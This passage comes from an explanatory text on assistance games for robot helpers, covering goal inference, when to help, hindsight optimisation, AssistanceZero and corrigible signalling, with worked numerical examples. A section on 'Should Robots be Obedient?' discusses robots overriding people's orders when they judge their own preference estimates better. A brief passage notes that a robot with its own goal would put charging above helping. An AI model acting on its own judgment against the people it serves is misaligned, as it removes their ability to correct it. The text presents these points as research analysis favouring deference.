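Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeated the comparison with 500 random sets of reward parameters, using 3 features in one condition and 10 in the other. After instructive demonstrations, the robot had lower regret, and its estimated rewards and predicted paths were closer to the true ones. The advantage in estimating rewards and predicting paths was larger with 3 features, which suggests that a simpler reward is easier to teach.

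The robot in this experiment ran an ordinary IRL algorithm throughout, with nothing in it to account for teaching, but it still learned more. The result also depended on how reliable the robot assumed the person to be, a setting much like β. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing, while one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between rewards that share the same best path.

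The people in this experiment were all simulated. They knew the true weights as numbers, knew which algorithm the robot used, and could compute the totals it expected. The real people in Ho and colleagues' experiments also changed their behaviour to teach, but they were teaching another person, and nobody asked them to calculate anything. The grid experiment shows how useful a very well-informed teacher could be, but a robot's owner would probably be less useful.

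### Separating learning from acting

In an apprenticeship game, the robot finishes learning before it starts work. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, by Shah, Freire and colleagues, argues that this separation limits how the robot can plan. A reward-learning system uses one module to estimate what the person wants and another to act on that estimate. An assistant does both in a single process, so it can make plans that depend on what it expects to learn later. Rohin Shah described this argument in a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL.

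In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three pies have the same crust. The robot should make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants, and then add it.

We can put numbers on this. Suppose each kind of pie is equally likely to be the right one, the right pie is worth 10 when it is finished, and a wrong one is worth nothing. Making the crust, asking and adding the filling each take one step, and Alice comes home after two steps. With γ = 0.9, there are three plans to compare:

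| Plan | Steps | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Make the crust, guess the filling | 2 | 2.70 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie | 5 | 5.90 |
| Make the crust, wait, ask, add the filling | 4 | 6.56 |

A robot that has stopped learning can only guess. A robot that learns first and acts afterwards can follow the second plan, but the third requires it to act before it has finished learning, while expecting an answer later. In this example, most of the gain comes from being able to ask. Combining learning and acting adds a further gain, which would be larger if the crust took longer to make.

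The second benefit Shah describes is that an assistant asks only questions that matter for what it will do. A robot that only aimed to learn Alice's reward might ask what colour she would paint her house. Her answer would be informative about her reward, but it wouldn't help the robot with dinner. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) makes the same argument for an assistant that gives advice and has to learn about the person's biases as well as their reward. However, a robot can get part of this benefit without fully combining the two stages. For example, the weighted version of PAC-EIG already concentrates on states the robot would visit.

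The third benefit is that the robot can learn by watching the person and help during the same task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A reward learner would watch her make the whole pie and help only the next time.

Switching back and forth between the learning and acting modules doesn't solve the problem. As long as they plan separately, the acting module can't decide to make a crust by accounting for the information the learning module will later get about the filling.

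These arguments concern ideal agents. Shah says the paper is about whether people would want optimal assistance and does not cover how to build it. An ideal assistant has to keep a probability for every reward Alice might have, update those probabilities after each action she takes, and plan for everything she might do later. This is again a POMDP, and all but small POMDPs take too much computation to solve exactly.

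### When replay is enough

A robot doesn't always need to solve that harder problem. Shah and colleagues show that assistance is equivalent to reward learning if all communication happens before the robot acts. The combined approach then has no advantage, because the robot has nothing more to learn while it acts.

A robot can do many useful jobs without modelling a person. If someone stacks the dirty mugs by the sink, presses a button and goes to bed, the robot can wash the mugs and put them in the rack. Its model has no person in it, which is accurate because nobody is in the kitchen. The robot also doesn't need to decide when to help, because the person decided that by pressing the button.

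The person has to hand over the whole task, though, and the state has to include everything that matters for it. A half-full mug of tea by the sink may be a dirty mug or a drink someone plans to finish, and the robot can't tell which from a reward for clean mugs in the rack. If the person comes back for the tea while the robot is working, they are sharing the kitchen again, and the robot has to allow for where the person is going.

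## Deciding when to help

A robot that shares a room with someone has to choose when to act as well as what to do. In the corridor of five cells, after the person's first step right, the robot gave a probability of 0.847 that cell 5 was the person's goal. Suppose there is a workbench at each end, and the robot is holding a board that it can cut to fit either one. The correct cut saves the person work and earns a reward of 4, while the wrong cut ruins the board and earns −20. Each step of delay reduces the reward by 1, and we ignore discounting.

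If the robot cuts the board for cell 5 now, the expected gain is 0.847 × 4 − 0.153 × 20, or about 0.3. That is slightly better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. But the robot could also watch one more step before deciding:

| Person's second step | Chance of this step | Probability of cell 5 afterwards | Value of cutting for cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.764 | 0.965 | 3.15 |
| Left | 0.236 | 0.466 | −8.81 |

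If the person steps right, the robot makes the cut. If the person turns back, a cut for either bench would lose on average, so the robot doesn't cut. Waiting is therefore worth 0.764 × 3.15 − 1, or about 1.4. The robot should wait, even though its best guess is cell 5 now and will still be cell 5 if the person steps right.

Cutting breaks even when the robot is 83% sure of the goal, but because it can also wait, it should cut immediately only if it is at least 91% sure. The decision depends as much on the penalty for a wrong cut as on the probabilities. If the board were scrap cardboard and the penalty were 1, cutting immediately would be worth 3.2 and waiting 2.3.

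A robot that plans for a fixed mean reward assigns no value to watching another step or asking a question.

### The goal as a hidden state

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli) introduced the hidden-goal MDP, a model that includes the option of waiting. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) developed the model further and tested it with people. The person has one goal from a finite list and keeps it until the task ends. The robot sees the state and the person's actions but not the goal. The two take turns, and the robot may do nothing on any of its turns. It maximises the person's reward, treating the person's policy as fixed.

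The robot updates its probabilities for the goals with Bayes' theorem, as in Bayesian IRL. It starts with a softmax model of the person and adjusts it to their habits. Suppose the softmax predicts that someone carrying a mug to the rack will go through the gap 69% of the time, and the designer gives this prediction the weight of ten observed trips. If the person then goes past the stove five times in a row, the estimate for the gap falls to 6.9/15, or 46%. The robot can learn this habit without concluding that the person likes the stove, because it finds out the goal at the end of each task.

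Finding the best policy for a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even when the outcome of every action is certain. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and researchers generally expect it to take impractically long in the worst case. Fern and colleagues therefore used short-sighted rules that estimate the goal and choose the action that looks best now. When the robot looked three moves ahead in one simulation, it saved the person 62% of their actions instead of 54%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03.

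### Help that a person can ignore

Short-sighted rules work best when unwanted help does no harm. Fern and colleagues proved a guarantee for tasks where the robot offers a "helper action" before each of the person's moves. The person accepts the offer if it suits their goal and otherwise carries on without penalty.

In these tasks, the robot should offer the action that suits the largest share of the goals that are still possible. Each refusal then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited at least half the goals, the refusal rules those out. If it suited fewer, then every other action also suits less than half, so whichever one the person chooses instead rules out the rest. With eight equally likely goals, the person refuses at most three times. With 226 folders on a computer, the limit is seven.

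The proof assumes that people never refuse useful help and never choose an action that doesn't suit their goal. If a person slips even once, the robot could permanently rule out the true goal, a problem that the softmax avoids. The proof also assumes that the robot knows which actions people consider acceptable for each goal.

Fern and colleagues tested their rules on 12 computer science students in two games. In the first, the player walked through a grid of small rooms to fetch wood, food or gold, and the robot opened doors. There was no penalty for opening a wrong door, so the robot always opened one. The better of two rules saved 55% of the actions an efficient player would need alone. Opening doors at random would save 25%, and a robot that knew the goal would save 78%.

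In the second game, the player cooked one of eight recipes and the robot could fetch, mix and heat ingredients. Under one rule, the robot waited until it was very sure of the recipe and saved 54% of the player's actions. Under the other, it acted sooner and saved 64%. Waiting mattered less here than in the example of the board because mistakes in the game were easy to fix. The player could put a wrong ingredient back on the shelf, and Fern and colleagues had barred the robot from pouring, which nobody can undo.

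### Useful actions before the goal is clear

A robot may be able to help before it knows which goal a person has. If someone is steering a robot arm towards one of three pieces of food on a plate, moving the fork towards the plate helps whichever piece they want. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for sharing control of a robot based on this idea. The usual approach predicts a single goal and helps only once confidence in that prediction is high enough. In the paper's feeding experiment, it helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the required confidence.

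Their method, hindsight optimisation, computes how good each action would be if the robot knew the goal, then averages over the goals:

Q(a) = Σ P(g) Q_g(a)

The sum is over the possible goals g, and Q_g(a) is the value of action a when the goal is known to be g. Moving towards the plate has a high value for every piece of food, so it scores well even when the robot cannot tell which piece the person wants. The program runs 50 times a second, fast enough to respond to a joystick.

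The formula assumes that the robot will learn the goal by the next step. For the board, it gives waiting a value of 4 − 1 = 3, whatever the person has done so far, so the robot cuts only if it is 96% sure, instead of 91%. The error is worse when the robot can ask which bench the person wants. If the delay and interruption carry a total penalty of 1.5, asking is worth 2.5. That is more than waiting is really worth, but the formula still gives waiting a value of 3. A robot that uses hindsight optimisation therefore never asks, because it expects to learn the goal anyway. Javdani and colleagues accept this because someone moving a joystick constantly provides information.

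When the person and the robot move the arm together, its path depends partly on the robot. If the robot treated the whole path as the person's choice, it would become more confident in its existing guess about the goal. The program therefore infers the goal only from the person's joystick movements.

Ten people used hindsight optimisation to pick up objects from a table. They were faster and moved the joystick less than with the usual approach, but felt less in control and tended to prefer the slower approach, although the difference in preference wasn't statistically significant. One participant wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The researchers recruited 23 people for the harder feeding task, where hindsight optimisation was again faster, and this time people preferred it. A fully automatic robot was faster still, but it chose the piece of food itself.

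Javdani and colleagues also had people wrap boxes while a robot stamped others. When the robot used hindsight optimisation, people spent less time idle and less time colliding with it. Results for total time were mixed, partly because a robot using the usual approach could plan faster movements once it had inferred the person's goal with confidence.

### Putting another's reward into the helper's own

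Hidden-goal MDPs say nothing about a helper's own interests. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, modelled a helper that weighs the other's success against its own effort:

R(helper) = ρ E[R(other)] − cost of the helper's action

An agent helps when ρ is positive and hinders when ρ is negative. In the model, moving subtracts 1 from the agent's reward and standing still subtracts 0.1. A helper with ρ = 1 therefore takes a step only if it raises the other agent's expected reward by more than 0.9. With ρ = 9, a gain of just over 0.1 is enough.

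Ullman and colleagues wanted to explain how people recognise help, not to build a helper. They showed 20 adults short animations of a small figure and a large one in a maze with a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. The large figure might push the boulder out of the small one's way, push the small figure itself, or step aside. All of these can be help, though the movements look nothing alike. The viewers' judgements correlated with the model's at 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering.

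The helper in this model knows the other agent's goal and uses it to predict that agent's moves, so it has no reason to wait for more evidence. *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo et al., 2021) replaces the known goal with an estimate. In a Social MDP, each agent has a physical goal, such as reaching a landmark, and may also have a social goal. A cooperating agent adds its estimate of the other agent's reward to its own reward and updates the estimate as it watches. The paper also defines rewards for conflict, competition, coercion and exchange.

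Social MDPs also have levels. At level 1, the robot assumes the other agent has only a physical goal. At level 2, it considers that the other agent may have a social goal too. The difference matters if someone is clearing a table for a guest. A level 1 robot might infer that the person wants an empty table and put away the laptop the guest is about to use, while a level 2 robot can represent the person's wish to help the guest.

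A household robot probably shouldn't have the physical goal. If it gained 10 by charging its battery and the person would gain 4 from its help, it would charge instead of helping. In an assistance game, charging is worthwhile only because a charged robot can help more later.

### Learning the timing from a human helper

A designer may find it hard to write down the costs of interrupting, helping wrongly and helping too late. Soh and Demiris's *When and How to Help* (2013) describes a wheelchair that instead learns from recordings of a person who already knew when to help its driver. One part of the program learns the probability that the helper would step in, given the driver's commands, the chair's speed and the distances to obstacles. The other learns what the helper does after stepping in. The chair takes over when the probability reaches 0.5.

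Twelve able-bodied people drove the chair around an office while the program limited how sharply they could turn right. The limit raised their average lap time from 48.5 to 76.7 seconds. When a human helper took over at the sharp right turns, the average fell to 44.6 seconds. When the chair provided the help itself, after learning from that single lap, the average was 56.1 seconds. The lap with the chair's help always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement over the unassisted lap.

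The helper deliberately left gentler right turns to the driver. Soh and Demiris worried about "learned helplessness", in which a child who gets too much help stops developing the skill. A robot that only minimised lap time would take over at every turn. Copying a therapist can let a robot act on aims that nobody wrote into its reward.

But this is behaviour cloning applied to helping, so it has the same weaknesses. The chair cannot work out whether a new driver needs help at different moments. The threshold of 0.5 also treats unnecessary and missing help as equally bad, which would be a mistake for a robot about to cut a board.

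### Adding instructions

People also tell a helper what they want, often incompletely. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from both words and actions. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for themselves and the robot, and mentions the robot's part. A language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under each possible plan. CLIPS multiplies this estimate by the likelihood of the person's actions, then chooses the robot's actions to reduce the expected cost over all the goals that remain possible.

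Suppose the person in the corridor asks for long screws after the first step right, a request that is three times as likely if they are going to cell 5. The probability of cell 5 rises from 0.847 to 0.943. Cutting immediately is now worth 2.6 and waiting 2.1, so the robot can start cutting. In tests on cooperative planning tasks, CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and gave more useful help than both a system that followed instructions literally and versions of CLIPS that used only words or only actions.

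### An assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a building game in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The player sees a transparent plan of a house, and the assistant has to infer the plan from what the player builds. Each action that brings the building closer to the plan earns a reward of 1, and each action that takes it further away earns −1.

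The assistant's neural network estimates how likely each type of block is to belong at each of the 1,100 positions in the grid, because there are too many possible houses for any program to store a probability for each one. The total reward is the sum of the rewards for each block, so these estimates are enough to compute the expected reward of placing any block. They don't record connections between blocks, such as that the walls will be either all brick or all wood, so the network has to update its estimates for the other positions when the player places a brick.

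The same network predicts the player's next action, generates candidate actions for the assistant and estimates the total future reward. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, uses these outputs to try out sequences of moves. The assistant can therefore account for the player's next actions, including those that will reveal more of the plan.

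Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns to act without separately predicting the goal. Most of the blocks it placed at first were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. The table shows how the assistants did with a simulated player on houses they hadn't seen in training.

| Assistant | Player's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
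|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly. This partly answers the objection that planning over beliefs takes too much computation for a working robot, because most of the computation can be done before the robot works with people. Training still needs a fast simulator and a realistic simulated person.

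The quality of the assistant depended heavily on the simulated person it trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight, including one that was approximately Boltzmann-rational. It completed 96% of a house in five minutes, while real players completed 42%. Training with this player, or with another that simply maximised reward, produced the worst assistants. The best assistants trained with players that combined imitation of real people with planning, and the player Laidlaw and colleagues chose from this group completed 44% in the same time. This result is a reason for caution about Bayesian IRL, which usually relies on the same kind of softmax model. However, a player that builds so fast is much more reliable than a real one, so a softmax with a lower β might have done better.

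Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer building actions than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitating assistant. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others itself.

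A wrong block does little harm and is easy to remove, so the assistant can guess. In a kitchen with hot pans and other people's mugs, an assistant would have to wait more often.

### What an efficient learner can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee that its policy is close to the best possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves such guarantees for a simpler game that a person and an assistant repeat for T rounds. In each round, the person learns what they want this time and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The assistant learns the size of the reward but not what the person wanted.

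They measure success by assistance regret:

α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players received)

The best pair is the policy for the person and the policy for the assistant that together would have earned the most reward over all T rounds. The players have to match that reward when α = 1, and only a fraction of it when α is smaller.

Even a small game with ten possible goals and five actions for each player has about 30 billion pairs of policies, because the person has 5¹⁰ policies and the assistant has 5⁵. But if we fix the assistant's response to each of the person's five actions, the person can pick the best action for each goal, so we only need to choose one response for each action. A new response adds less when the existing ones already serve most goals well, and there are known algorithms for problems with such diminishing returns.

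With these algorithms, both players can learn efficiently until their average reward per round is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so the shortfall per round becomes negligible. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the total grows only as fast as √T. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

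The 63% limit applies to the worst games, and an assistant may do much better in an ordinary one. The guarantee also requires the person to run a particular optimisation over everything they have wanted so far, while the assistant can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms. The theorem doesn't cover when to help, because the assistant always responds once in each round.

### Reading an action as a signal

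In some games, the person's first action can reveal the goal. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and each player will add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for shape A, and the person wants A. The person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted B would do that half the time, so ordinary IRL raises the probability of A only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33. B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person had put their block on top, the probability of B would have risen to 1. The person can't get shape A whatever they do, even if the robot assumes they are more reliable.

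Lazarski and Fisac's robot reasons one step further by assuming that the person knows how an ordinary robot interprets actions. Such a person will put the block on top if they want B, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. This way, the person can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot corrigible, meaning here that the person can always redirect it.

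They proved that this one round of reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the person's reward. The office game with paperclips and staples fails the second condition, because a person who slightly prefers staples has to give up some reward to signal that both matter. In games that meet both conditions, finding the policy takes about as much computation as planning for known goals.

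The method relies on people choosing their actions as signals. Suppose they don't, and people who want B still put their block at the side half the time. If each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1, the ordinary robot and the person score 1.6 on average, because the robot always completes B. The robot that looks for signals scores 1.2 with such people, compared with 2 if they do signal. But someone who gets the wrong shape from this robot can learn to place the block differently next time, whereas nothing they did would change the ordinary robot's choice. Lazarski and Fisac tested the method only in calculations, with no human participants.

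### When the robot should defer

All these methods can fail if the robot's model of the person is wrong. After the person takes one step to the right in the corridor, a robot that assumes β = 5 assigns a probability of 99.98% to cell 5 and calculates an expected gain of almost 4 from cutting the board. If β is really 1, the expected gain is 0.3, and waiting would have been better. If the person is only pacing while on the phone, the step gives no evidence about the goal, and cutting the board loses 8 on average. A robot that did nothing until asked would avoid this loss.

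Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this choice in *Should Robots be Obedient?* When people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that correctly infers those preferences can do better than one that always obeys. But this advantage can disappear if the robot misjudges how reliable people are or if its model of their preferences leaves out a feature they care about. Milli and colleagues examined ways for a robot to detect such errors and suggested that robots decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

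If a missing feature, such as the distance from a laptop, has made the robot confident of the wrong reward, deferring to the person protects them from its mistake, though the robot also misses some chances to help. Deferring protects them less when they can't see what the robot is about to do or don't have time to object.

### People who would rather do it themselves

Help can be unwelcome even when the robot infers the goal correctly and acts at the right moment. The people who picked up objects faster with the robot's help felt less in control, even though they got the objects they were reaching for. Someone learning to drive a wheelchair may benefit from completing a turn without help, even if it takes too long.

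In principle, a designer can include these wishes in the reward, for instance by subtracting an amount whenever the robot does a step the person wanted to do. As with the coffee, recordings of someone working alone don't show how much to subtract, so the robot has to learn this from how people respond when it offers help.

The robot can collect that evidence at little risk by making an offer that the person can ignore. It could bring the board to the bench, mark where it would cut, and wait for a nod. If the person picks up the saw instead, the robot has learned something about what they enjoy, and the board is still whole. Offers become disruptive if they come every few seconds, and none of the models above would account for this unless the designer included interruptions in the reward.

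### Helping without inferring a goal

*AvE* (2020) proposes helping a person without inferring their goal. The robot tries to increase the person's empowerment, which measures how much their actions can influence what happens next. When each action has only one possible outcome, the person's empowerment over n steps is log₂ of the number of different states they could reach in n steps. If a chair blocks the gap and the person can reach only four places, their empowerment is 2 bits. If moving the chair opens up four more, it rises to 3 bits. The robot should therefore move the chair, whether the person wants the rack, the fridge or something that isn't on the list of goals.

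AvE showed that this can work better than goal inference when the goals are ambiguous or the robot's list of them is wrong. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in continuous tasks, so AvE replaced it with an approximate measure of how varied the reachable states are. It used this measure to help people land the spacecraft in Lunar Lander.

Empowerment counts all reachable states equally, so the robot would work as hard to open a route to an empty corner as to the sink. It also gives the robot little reason to finish anything. An uncut board can still be cut to fit either bench, so cutting it reduces the person's options. Even after the person has reached cell 5 and picked up a pencil to mark the length, a robot that only preserves their options would leave the board whole.
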